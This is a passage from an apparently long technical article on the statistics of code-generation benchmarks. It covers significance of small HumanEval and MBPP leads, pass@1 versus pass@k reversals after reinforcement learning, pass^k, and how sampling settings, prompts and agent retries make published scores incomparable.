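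*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) presents StarCoder2-15B as competitive with models more than twice its size because it outperforms CodeLlama-34B on both MBPP and MBPP+. StarCoder2-15B scores 66.2% on MBPP and 53.1% on MBPP+. By Eval-Arena's most generous thresholds, CodeLlama-34B would have to score at most 62.5% on MBPP for that lead to be significant, and at most 48.9% on MBPP+. Because "competitive" is a weaker claim than "better", it doesn't require a significant lead, but it does require ruling out a large deficit. Eval-Arena's README lists both StarCoder 2 and Code Llama among papers with results of low significance, and adds that low significance does not make a result wrong.

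Rankings can also depend on a few problems. *WizardCoder* (2023) claims second place on HumanEval+ for its 34B model, which solved two more problems than GPT-3.5.

A more recent example is *Seed-Coder* (2025), which introduces an 8B base model trained on data that language models helped to select. The closest comparison is with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Benchmark | Seed-Coder-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Lead in problems |
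|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 77.4% | 72.0% | 9 |
| HumanEval+ | 68.3% | 67.1% | 2 |
| MBPP (378 tasks) | 82.0% | 79.4% | 10 |
| MBPP+ | 69.0% | 68.3% | 3 |

The nine-problem lead on HumanEval could be significant if the two models disagree on few enough problems. The other three leads are below Eval-Arena's thresholds, and on MBPP+ a third model, OpenCoder-8B, beats both with 70.4%. The stricter tests reduce the HumanEval lead from nine problems to two. In a different experiment, described below, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62% on HumanEval, ten points lower than in this table. Differences in settings can produce gaps of that size, which is larger than the nine-problem lead.

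*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* reports scores for four models, two of which can't be ranked against each other. One scores 71.3% on HumanEval+ and 65.9% on MBPP+, while the other scores 70.1% and 66.1%. The first is ahead by two problems on HumanEval+ and behind by one on MBPP+. The best of the four models leads both by at least 6.7 points on HumanEval+ and 5.0 on MBPP+. Those gaps are inside the uncertain range on each benchmark, but they favor the same model on both.

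### Differences between training runs and between groups of models

The training seed also affects comparisons of training methods. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured its effect by training ten 7B models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. The final models averaged 11.89% on HumanEval, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The standard deviation averaged 1.11 points across 21 training checkpoints. The experiment's 13 benchmarks did not include MBPP.

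With a standard deviation of 1.75, two runs of the same recipe would differ by 4.9 points or more about one time in 20. A researcher who trains one model on each of two datasets and finds a three-point difference on HumanEval therefore has little evidence that one dataset is better. This estimate of the standard deviation comes from only ten low-scoring models, so it may not apply to stronger ones.

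Madaan and colleagues note that the variation between seeds is well below the 95% confidence interval, which averaged ±3.98 points on HumanEval. But that interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the standard deviation between seeds is better compared with a single standard error. The standard error is about 2.0 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is 1.11. For the final models the two are closer, at about 2.5 and 1.75 points.

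Variation between seeds also cannot replace a paired test. It leaves out data noise, because all ten models answered the same 164 problems. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds had no effect beyond ordinary noise, about 5% of the pairs should differ at p < 0.05. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and fewer than 5% did on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

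For decisions during training, Madaan and colleagues suggest measuring how much probability the model assigns to the reference solution, which is more sensitive than the pass rate. On HumanEval, the average of this measure was 124 times its standard deviation between seeds, compared with 6.8 times for the pass rate. A high ratio means that a measure is steady across seeds, but a measure that never changed would be steady too, and useless. The probability-based measure also tracked training progress more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 with the order of the checkpoints, compared with 0.79 for the pass rate. However, it doesn't show whether the model's own programs work.

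Some papers report significance tests, but for a different question. In *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025) tested 20 open models with 0.4 to 10 billion parameters on HumanEval, MBPP and Mercury, another Python benchmark, drawing ten samples per problem. They divided the models into three groups by size and used an analysis of variance, which checks whether the differences between groups are large compared with those within them. Pass@1 differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.034). In pairwise tests, the largest models beat the middle group by 17 points (p = 0.044), but their 14-point lead over the smallest group was not significant (p = 0.087).

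A 14-point difference on HumanEval would be decisive between two models, but it is not significant here because the test treats the models as a random sample, and models of similar size have very different scores. In the smallest group, scores range from 3% for PolyCoder 0.4B to 59% for OpenCodeInterpreter 1.3B. With so few models per group, the test can detect only a very large difference. The result is about whether larger models tend to be better, not whether one particular model beats another.

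Even the significant result is doubtful, because the analysis counts 20 models' scores on three benchmarks as 60 separate observations, although a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. This is the same mistake as treating ten answers to one problem as answers to ten different problems. Averaging each model's three scores first leaves 20 observations, and the same analysis of the published averages then gives p = 0.29. Larger models may still be better on average, as other evidence suggests, but the scores of these 20 models don't establish it.

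### When small gains add up

A gain that fails the sign test may still be real. Suppose system A is truly five points better than system B on HumanEval, and both score near 50%. With one answer per problem, the observed gap will reach the 7.7 points needed for significance only about one time in four, so a tester who dismissed every non-significant gain would miss most real improvements of this size.

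Reporting only the significant gains overstates the better model's advantage. In this example, the gaps that pass the threshold average about 10 points, twice the true advantage. A significant lead on a small benchmark is therefore probably exaggerated, especially if nobody published the comparisons that fell short of significance.

The higher-scoring system is still more likely to be the better one. If every true gap seemed equally plausible beforehand, a lead of four HumanEval problems, with scores near 50%, would mean about a 73% chance that the leading system is better. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two free models, but it is weak support for a claim that a new training method works.

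The other reply in the README is that consistent gains across several benchmarks can be significant together even when none is significant alone. Wang gives a simple way to combine them, which is to divide each gain by its standard error, add the results, and divide the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. Four independent gains of one standard error each combine to 4/√4, or two standard errors, which is just significant. A tester can also give some benchmarks more weight, for instance those with more problems.

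Rozière and colleagues trained each Code Llama model further on Python code and reported "significant gains" without a statistical test. The table below expresses these gains in standard errors, using Wang's approximation that a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score.

| Model size | HumanEval gain | In standard errors | MBPP gain | In standard errors | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
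| 7B | 4.9 points | 1.3 | 6.2 points | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 13B | 7.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 34B | 4.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 70B | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

None of the four HumanEval gains reaches 1.96 standard errors, and only one of the MBPP gains does. But all eight are positive, and together they come to 4.0 standard errors. That total somewhat overstates the evidence, because the gains are not independent. The four model sizes were trained on the same extra data and answered the same problems. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It is still unclear whether the extra training helped the 34B model in particular.

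Combining gains across benchmarks works less well when the benchmarks overlap. HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same problems, so leads on both are not independent. Seed-Coder's combined lead over Qwen2.5-Coder is 2.1 standard errors on HumanEval and MBPP, which would be significant, but only 0.5 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The second figure better indicates whether Seed-Coder solves more problems correctly, because the original tests accept more incorrect programs.

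## When pass@1 and pass@k rank systems differently

A system can lead clearly at pass@1 and still trail at pass@10, because pass@k for k above 1 is a different quantity, not a more precise measurement of pass@1. Suppose system A has a 0.5 probability of solving any problem on each attempt, while system B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, A solves 99.9% of the problems (1 − 0.5^10) and B still solves 50%. The table adds a third system, whose success probabilities follow the U-shaped Beta distribution that Wang uses to model real systems.

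| Success probabilities | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every problem (A) | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| U-shaped Beta distribution | 50% | 62.5% | 82.4% | 94.4% |
| 1 on half the problems, 0 on the rest (B) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These are true values, so drawing more samples would not bring the columns together.

### Why the spread of success probabilities matters

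The three systems differ only in how their success probabilities are spread across the problems. A second attempt helps on problem i only if the first fails and the second passes, which happens with probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Pass@2 therefore exceeds pass@1 by the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This average also determines how noisy a single-run score is, so systems with noisier single-run scores gain more from a second attempt.

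In the repeated LeetCode runs by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same pass@1, but Gemini's average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) was about twice Claude's. Adding each model's average to its pass@1 gives a pass@2 of about 57.5% for Claude and 62.8% for Gemini, so a second attempt would widen the gap from 0.8 points to 5.3.

At larger k, the hardest problems determine the score. A system that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 0.6% chance of failing 100 times in a row. At a success rate of 1% the chance is 37%, and at 0.1% it is 90%. Pass@100 is therefore roughly the share of problems that the system solves more than 1% of the time, and a success rate of 5% counts almost as much as one of 95%.

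Two systems change order between pass@1 and pass@k only if one has the higher average solve rate and the other has fewer problems it almost never solves. In the earlier example, the steady system always solves the same 62.2% of HumanEval, and the variable system solves each problem with probability 0.6. The steady system leads by 2.2 points at pass@1 but trails by 22 at pass@2, where the variable system reaches 84%.

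Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, and Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, independently derive a limit on how often the order can change. They compare the share of problems on which each system's success probability falls below some level x. If one system has the smaller share at every x, it leads at every k. Otherwise, the order can change at most as many times as the two shares swap places while x goes from 0 to 1. For the steady and variable systems, the shares swap once, at x = 0.6, so the steady system can never regain the lead.

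### Published reversals on HumanEval

The ranking of Codex-12B and LLaMA-65B, a general-purpose model from Meta, reverses between pass@1 and pass@100. The figures come from Chen and colleagues and from *LLaMA* (2023), which also lists Google's PaLM-540B. The two Code Llama rows come from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023).

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
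| Codex-12B | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| PaLM-540B | 26.2% | – | 76.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 23.7% | – | 79.3% |
| Code Llama Instruct 13B | 42.7% | 71.6% | 91.6% |
| Code Llama Instruct 34B | 41.5% | 77.2% | 93.5% |

Codex-12B leads LLaMA-65B by 5.1 points at pass@1 but trails it by 7.0 at pass@100. PaLM-540B falls between them on both measures, so the order of all three models reverses. Chen and colleagues also report 70.2% for Codex with 100 samples, which would put it slightly further behind LLaMA-65B.

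The sampling settings differ between the models and between the columns. Meta's researchers sampled LLaMA at a temperature of 0.1 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with k, and used 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100 when they compared Codex models of different sizes. Since sampling settings are part of a system, the two LLaMA scores strictly speaking belong to two systems that share a model. The published rankings do reverse, but k may not be the only cause.

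Chance may also have contributed. If we ignore the precision gained from pairing and from averaging over samples, Codex's lead at pass@1 is about one standard error and LLaMA's lead at pass@100 is about one and a half. A paired test would be more precise, but it requires both models' results on each problem.

Code Llama's 34B instruction-following model solves two fewer problems than the 13B model at pass@1 but leads it by 5.6 points at pass@10. The larger model may be able to solve more of the problems, but not reliably on the first attempt.

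*How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024) used the same sampling method for the 13B Python version and the 70B version of Code Llama. On problems based on HumanEval, the 13B version scored 37.2% at pass@1, 73.2% at pass@10 and 89.9% at pass@100, while the 70B version scored 17.7%, 61.0% and 90.8%. The 70B version's 19.5-point deficit at pass@1 had disappeared by pass@100, where its 0.9-point lead is too small to mean much. With greedy decoding, the 70B version led by 50.0% to 40.8%, so its low pass@1 score came from the sampling and not from a lack of ability.

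A larger k can also widen a lead. Codex-S is Codex trained further on correct standalone functions that Chen and colleagues collected from programming contests and open-source projects. Averaged over model sizes, it beat Codex by 6.5 points at pass@1 and 15.1 at pass@100, with the best temperature for each. The lead may not widen at every size. The 12B Codex-S scored 37.7% at pass@1 and 77.5% at pass@100, which put it ahead of Codex-12B by 8.9 and 5.2 points respectively, although these figures do not all use the best temperatures.

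### Does reinforcement learning lower pass@k?

The best-known dispute over such reversals concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and is trained to make successful kinds of answer more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the original models overtook them at large k.

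In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems. After 450 training steps, pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. A histogram of success rates on another mathematics benchmark, Minerva, showed the change in spread directly. The trained model had become more like system B, with more problems at a success rate near 1, fewer at a low but nonzero rate, and more at exactly 0.

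Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. The trained model's less random output only partly explains its lower pass@k. When they raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the original model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the original's.

For code, they tested a 7B model, Coder-R1, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, and a 14B model, DeepCoder, on LiveCodeBench only. They report the same trends as in mathematics. However, the code comparison does not start from a raw base model. Coder-R1 was trained from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepCoder from a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

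They also list which LiveCodeBench problems numbered 400 to 450 each 7B model could solve. The original solved 23 and Coder-R1 solved 20, with 19 in common. Only the original solved four of the problems, and only Coder-R1 solved one, which gives p = 0.375 on a sign test. This list fits their conclusion but is weak evidence for it.

Yang examined whether such reversals are statistically sound. The data must show both that the trained model is ahead at some small k and that it is behind at some larger one. To test this, Yang computed a confidence band for the whole curve of differences, pairing the two models problem by problem. Separate error bars at each k cannot establish both, because the estimates all reuse the same samples.

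Of nine public models tested under their usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had studied four of the nine. The curves visibly crossed for all four, but three of the crossings were not statistically supported.

These negative results do not show that the reversals are absent. For one model that visibly fell behind, Yang calculated that 1,000 problems with 256 samples each had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss. Adding problems helps more than adding samples. For another model, at a stricter significance level, 4,000 problems with 128 samples each would detect a loss 88% of the time, while 1,000 problems with 512 samples each would use the same computing and detect it 49% of the time. HumanEval cannot confirm losses of about two points, the size Yang found, because they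 are below the sign test's 3.7-point floor.

Yang tested two 1.5B reasoning models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, on the 542 coding problems in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, both beat their original model at pass@1, and neither was significantly worse at any k up to 64. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both were significantly worse at every k, because the limit cut off 61% to 82% of their answers but only 50% of the original model's. The token limit, which many papers don't report, can therefore change which model scores higher.

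Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 mathematics problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. This test showed a real reversal for two 1.5B models. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead of its original model at pass@1 but 2.0 points behind at pass@128, and ProRL went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 points behind. The results did not support such a loss for two 7B models.

A few problems caused both reversals. For each of the 1.5B models, there were 33 problems (3.1%) that the original solved at least once in 128 attempts but the trained model never solved. Without these problems, both reversals disappear. In most of its attempts at them, the trained model repeated the same wrong answer, but it improved on many other problems that had been just as hard. For example, the original model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other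 not at all.

In Liu's theoretical account of how training can do this, a system chooses among solution strategies, and training moves probability toward those that succeed most often. Suppose strategy X solves 90% of the problems, strategy Y solves the other 10%, and the system chooses X 80% of the time. Pass@1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If training raises the share of X to 99%, pass@1 rises to 89%. But each attempt at a problem that needs Y now succeeds only 1% of the time, so pass@k is lower than before training from k = 3 onward, and pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 96%.

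Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must make some problem harder. If, in addition, the hardest problems depend only on strategies with below-average success, pass@1 and pass@k rank the systems in opposite orders. Neither assumption has to hold for a real model. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can raise pass@1 without making any problem harder.

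*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of Yue and colleagues' diagnosis but disputes that the limitation is permanent. In standard training, a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, although those are the problems where it has most to learn. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can enable the model to solve them and raise pass@k at large k.

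The results also depend on how the compared models were trained. Yang trained models from one starting point, using either reinforcement learning or worked solutions, and tested them on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 samples on the hardest. Four reinforcement-trained models ended 10 to 17 problems behind the original model, although only one reversal met the full standard of proof. A model trained on worked solutions was never behind the original and ended 24 problems ahead, which resembles the Codex-S result.

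*LUMOS* (2026) compares OLMo2 models trained with reinforcement learning to ones trained on examples. On HumanEval, their ranking reverses between pass@1 and pass@8 at both 13B and 7B, but in opposite directions. At 13B, the reinforcement-trained model led at pass@1, 45.3% to 44.8%, but trailed at pass@8, 54.4% to 59.0%. At 7B, the reinforcement-trained model was 1.3 points behind at pass@1 and 1.3 points ahead at pass@8. Most of these gaps amount to a few problems or fewer, so they don't support a general rule. The evidence that reinforcement learning lowers pass@k is weaker for code than for mathematics.

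### Choosing a program without the tests

Pass@k assumes that someone can pick a correct program from the k samples. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that knows the unit tests. A programmer who asks for a function usually has no such oracle.

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker that can pick a correct program from k samples whenever there is one. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" measured how much such a checker raises the score. The 12B Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests chose the program, and 44.5% when the choice was the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. The tests therefore added 39.8 points to the single-sample score, and the model's own probabilities added 6.8, about a sixth as much.

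Other ways of choosing a program did no better than picking the one with the highest mean log-probability. Picking by total log-probability, which penalizes long programs, could be slightly worse than picking at random. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to describe code, and chose the program from which it was most likely to reproduce the original description. This did better than picking at random.

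Filtering programs with a few real tests can come close to the oracle's score. Each task description in the APPS benchmark includes three examples of input and output, so a user would have them too. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex-12B and discarded those that failed the examples. On introductory problems, a single program was correct 4.1% of the time without filtering and 22.8% of the time with it. At least one of the 1,000 programs was correct for 25.0% of problems, so filtering achieved about nine tenths of the gain possible from choosing among them.

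Pass@k is therefore a sensible measure for a developer who has good tests and can run k attempts. If the developer has to choose among the attempts in some other way, pass@k is an upper limit on the success rate. The 44.5% is the pass@1 of a different system, which adds a selection method to Codex-S.

### Lucky passes and weak tests

One objection to large k is that it rewards luck. Suppose a system cannot solve a problem, but 1% of its wrong programs happen to pass the tests. Its score on that problem should be 0, but its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@100 is 63%. If a tenth of the benchmark's problems were like this, luck would add 0.1 points to pass@1 and 6.3 points to pass@100. The 6.3 points are almost as large as LLaMA-65B's pass@100 lead over Codex-12B, which was measured on the original HumanEval, a benchmark with few tests.

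Weak tests inflate pass@k more at large k when wrong programs pass only rarely. If every program makes the same undetected error, as in the MBPP character-removal task, pass@1 rises as much as pass@100.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use this objection against Yue and colleagues. In mathematics, a model can reach the right final number by faulty reasoning, and they argue that base models do so often enough to inflate pass@k. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if another language model judges the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained 32B model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

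Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the reasoning themselves. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. There were 25 such problems for each model. The original model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model did so for 23. This is good evidence that lucky answers do not explain everything, but GSM8K is easy, and on the harder AIME24 they could check only a handful of problems. If the automatic judge wrongly accepts even a small share of unsound reasoning, those errors also accumulate as k grows.

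For code, Yue and colleagues answer that guesswork almost never passes a full set of unit tests. That is convincing for HumanEval+ but less so for MBPP, which has few tests and includes them in its prompts. Wen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from another team, whose reinforcement-trained model stayed ahead of its original on the newer LiveCodeBench v6. A tester reporting pass@100 can reduce the doubt about guesswork by running stricter tests on the programs that passed, which requires no new samples.

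### Pass^k as a measure of consistency

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k independent attempts at a problem succeed, averaged over the problems, so rare lucky passes have almost no effect on it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. By contrast, they consider pass@k suited to finding a solution when good tests are available.

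For a problem with success probability p, pass^k is p^k. From n samples with c passes, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of k-sample subsets in which every program passes. With 3 passes out of 10, pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%, and pass@2 is 53.3%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the estimate is valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that changes later ones.

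Pass^k reverses the order that pass@k gave the three systems in the first table. Pass^10 is 0.1% for system A, 17.6% for the Beta system and 50% for system B. For a given pass@1, spreading the success probabilities toward 0 and 1 raises pass^k and lowers pass@k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) similarly proves that when conditions vary but are shared by all k attempts, the average of p^k is never below the kth power of the average p.

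If p is a system's probability of solving a given problem in one run, pass@2 is the average of 2p − p² across problems and pass^2 is the average of p², so the two always add up to twice pass@1. If two systems have the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 therefore has a lower pass^2, by the same amount.

Current models also rank differently under pass^k. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded in 29% of single attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 28%, but Gemini succeeded in all eight attempts on 18% of the tasks, while Kimi did so on almost none. A company that generates a new program for each customer request would prefer Gemini's consistency, while a developer with reliable tests and time for eight attempts would want to see pass@8 before choosing.

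## Sampling settings and retries that make pass@1 scores incomparable

Two papers can report pass@1 for the same model on the same 164 HumanEval problems but use different prompts, sampling settings or retry policies, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Results tables usually name only the model.

### One greedy answer or an average over samples

A problem that a model solves in 40% of its samples scores 0.4 when the tester averages over samples, but 0 or 1 with greedy decoding. Drawing more samples doesn't remove this difference.

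Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the program that the model would write most often when sampling. Suppose a model starts its program with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A it is equally likely to write any of ten programs, but after B it always writes the same one. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a program that the model would sample only 6% of the time, even though it would sample the program that starts with B 40% of the time.

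Greedy decoding usually gives a higher score than sampling. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that it did so on most of the tasks they tried. In the Code Llama example from the previous section, greedy decoding nearly tripled the 70B version's score.

Single-run scores and estimates from many samples are both called pass@1, sometimes in the same paper. *WizardCoder* uses a single attempt per problem in one comparison and an estimate from 200 samples in another. *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024), which tests whether looking up documentation helps models write code, scores one greedy program per problem on the data-science benchmark DS-1000. The developers of StarCoder2, one of the models it tests, had averaged over 40 samples on the same benchmark.

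A difference in the number of samples alone is much less serious. *StarCoder* (2023), which introduced an open 15.5-billion-parameter code model, used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through an API. Both sample sizes give unbiased estimates of pass@1. Under Wang's Beta model of success probabilities, the sampling noise at a HumanEval score near 33% is about 0.2 points with 200 samples and 0.6 points with 20. StarCoder scored 33.6% and OpenAI's code-cushman-001 scored 33.5%, which is a tie at either sample size. The paper's claim that StarCoder outperforms the OpenAI model therefore depends on MBPP, where StarCoder led 52.7% to 45.9%.

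### Why the best temperature depends on k

A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model has three options for the first token of a program, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At 0.8 these become about 65%, 28% and 7%. At 0.2 they become 97%, 3% and 0.01%.

Suppose also that only one of the three starts leads to a correct program, and that the model's probabilities are accurate, so the likeliest start is right on 60% of problems, the next on 30% and the last on 10%. The scores are then:

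| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 68% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 94% | over 99.9% |

With one attempt, the model scores best when it uses its most likely start. At a temperature of 0.8, it picks a different start about a third of the time, usually a worse one. With 100 attempts, the most likely start will come up anyway, so the score depends on how often the model samples the others. At 0.2, it hardly ever samples the third start, and most of the 100 samples begin the same way.

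Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters scored best on HumanEval at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The StarCoder team adopted the same two values, using 0.8 for every k above 1.

A tester who draws one set of samples at temperature 0.8 and computes every pass@k from it will therefore tend to get a low pass@1. This may have happened with the best-known Codex result, Codex-12B's 28.8%, since the figure's caption gives a temperature of 0.8 for all samples. The smaller model's pass@1 was best at 0.2, and if the same is true of the 12B model, 28.8% is lower than the pass@1 it would get at that setting.

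Top-p sampling also controls randomness, by restricting the model to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a limit p. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 0.95, while the StarCoder team used 0.5 on DS-1000. In the three-way example, a limit of 0.5 leaves only the first choice even at temperature 1. If the software applies temperature before top-p, the first choice has 97% of the probability at temperature 0.2, so a limit of 0.95 also leaves only that choice. Two testers who both report a temperature of 0.2 can therefore be sampling from different distributions.

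### Choosing settings on the benchmark itself

To compare Codex with GPT-Neo, an open general-purpose model, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and reported the best results, 6.4% for pass@1 and 21.3% for pass@100. For GPT-J, another open model, they chose from two temperatures. The pass@1 score for Tabnine, a code-completion product, came from a temperature of 0.4 and the pass@100 score from 0.8.

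Taking the best of three settings biases a score upward, just as reporting the best of several runs does, but the size of the bias depends on n. If all three temperatures were equally good, the best of three single runs would overstate a 6.4% score by about 1.1 points under the Beta model. With 200 samples per problem, as Chen and colleagues describe, the overstatement is less than 0.1 points. Their choice also helped a competitor rather than their own model, which makes Codex's lead more convincing.

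Unequal tuning effort is a bigger concern. A developer might try twenty combinations of prompt and temperature for a new model but run older models once with default settings. More samples don't correct this, because the tuned system does have a higher pass@1 on these problems, though it may not keep that advantage on others. On MBPP, a tester can choose settings on the separate validation set before running the test tasks. HumanEval has no such set, so anyone who tunes on it must either use the problems that determine the score or exclude some of its 164 problems from scoring.

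### Prompts, answer extraction and MBPP subsets

Before a test can run, the scoring program has to extract the answer from the model's output. A base model often keeps generating text after it finishes the function. Chen and colleagues stopped Codex as soon as it began a new class, function, comment, if-statement or print statement at the start of a line. Other testers let the model continue and remove the extra text afterwards with a clean-up program. A correct function can fail if either method cuts in the wrong place or leaves in text that is not code.

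Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, scored 57.9% on HumanEval in its developers' published results, but 44.5%, or 22 fewer problems, when Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) ran the same released model in *dQwen3.5*. The developers had generated up to 512 tokens with random sampling, turned off the rule that stops the output at certain strings, and cleaned up the answers with a separate program. Xue and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens and always filled in the position where the model was most confident. They did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

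A gap of this size is unusual. When Xue and colleagues compared 18 of their scores with published scores for the same models, the median difference was about two points. That would still be enough to reverse many of the close rankings on HumanEval.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 59.8% in Xue and colleagues' tests and 72.0% in *Seed-Coder*, a difference of 20 problems. The Seed-Coder team copied Qwen's published scores where they existed and otherwise used the evaluation scripts that Qwen's developers had released. That is a reasonable way to keep one table consistent, but it would not be reasonable to move the 72.0% into Xue and colleagues' table, because every other model there ran under different settings.

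Prompts cause smaller but frequent differences. *CodeRAG-Bench* reports 31.7% on HumanEval for a StarCoder2 model whose developers had reported 35.4%, and suggests that the original prompt may have included test cases. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* lists StarCoder at 33.6% and a "prompted" StarCoder at 40.8%.

On MBPP, Xue and colleagues changed only the markers around the code in the prompt, replacing the benchmark's own begin and end tags with an ordinary Python code block. Their smallest model, trained on 100 billion tokens, rose from 23.2% to 29.4%, while LLaDA-8B fell from 40.6% to 39.2%. The change also reversed the order of two versions of their largest model. The version with more training led 52.0% to 50.2% with the original tags but trailed 51.0% to 52.2% with the code block.

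MBPP scores also depend on which tasks the tester used. Dream-Coder-7B's developers reported 75.9% on the 378 tasks that EvalPlus selected, while Xue and colleagues measured 62.4% on the 500 test tasks. Every model they tested scored higher on MBPP+ than on MBPP, even though MBPP+ has stricter tests. Stricter tests can only lower the score of a given set of programs, so the 378 tasks must be easier or have clearer prompts. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) uses MBPP+ and a 257-task set called MBPP-Simple, and *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) uses MBPP+ as its MBPP evaluation.

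StarCoder's MBPP score is 52.7% in the StarCoder paper but 43.6% in *WizardCoder*. Both papers report 33.6% for the model on HumanEval, so the MBPP difference probably comes from something specific to that benchmark, such as the choice of tasks or the prompt.

Repeating a run does not reveal these differences. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) fixed the hardware, processed one request at a time and turned off random sampling. Repeated runs with the same prompt template then gave identical results, but changing the template still changed the scores.

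### Retries inside one attempt

Many coding agents run a program before submitting it. On HumanEval, an agent can use the examples in a problem's description as tests, generate programs until one passes, and submit that one. The hidden tests then score only that program. The result counts as pass@1 because the agent submitted one answer per problem, but it can be close to the underlying model's pass@k.

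Let p be the probability that one sample is correct, and q the probability that an incorrect program passes the visible examples. A sample fails the examples with probability f = (1 − p)(1 − q), if correct programs always pass them. The agent succeeds on attempt j if the first j − 1 samples fail the examples and the next one is correct, which has probability f^(j−1) × p. Adding these up for at most k independent attempts gives

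success probability = p × (1 − f^k)/(1 − f)

If every incorrect program fails the visible examples, q is 0 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k. Suppose instead that p is 0.5 and one incorrect program in ten passes the examples. The model alone succeeds 50% of the time, its pass@5 is 96.9%, and an agent with up to five attempts succeeds 89.2% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise the agent's rate only to 90.9%, because one in eleven of the programs that pass the examples is wrong.

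Such an agent is legitimate, since a programmer who supplies examples would want it to use them, but its score is misleading when listed alongside those of models that had one try. The pass@1 ranking in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* starts with two agents built on GPT-4, LATS at 94.4% and Reflexion at 91%. GPT-4 itself appears twice further down, at 82% and 67%, with figures from different sources. LATS therefore seems to add either 12 or 27 points to GPT-4, depending on which GPT-4 score a reader uses.

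### Simple retries against elaborate agents

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the advantage of three agents came from retrying. All three agents run the code they write. LDB debugs a failed program by following its execution step by step, LATS searches through a tree of alternative programs, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

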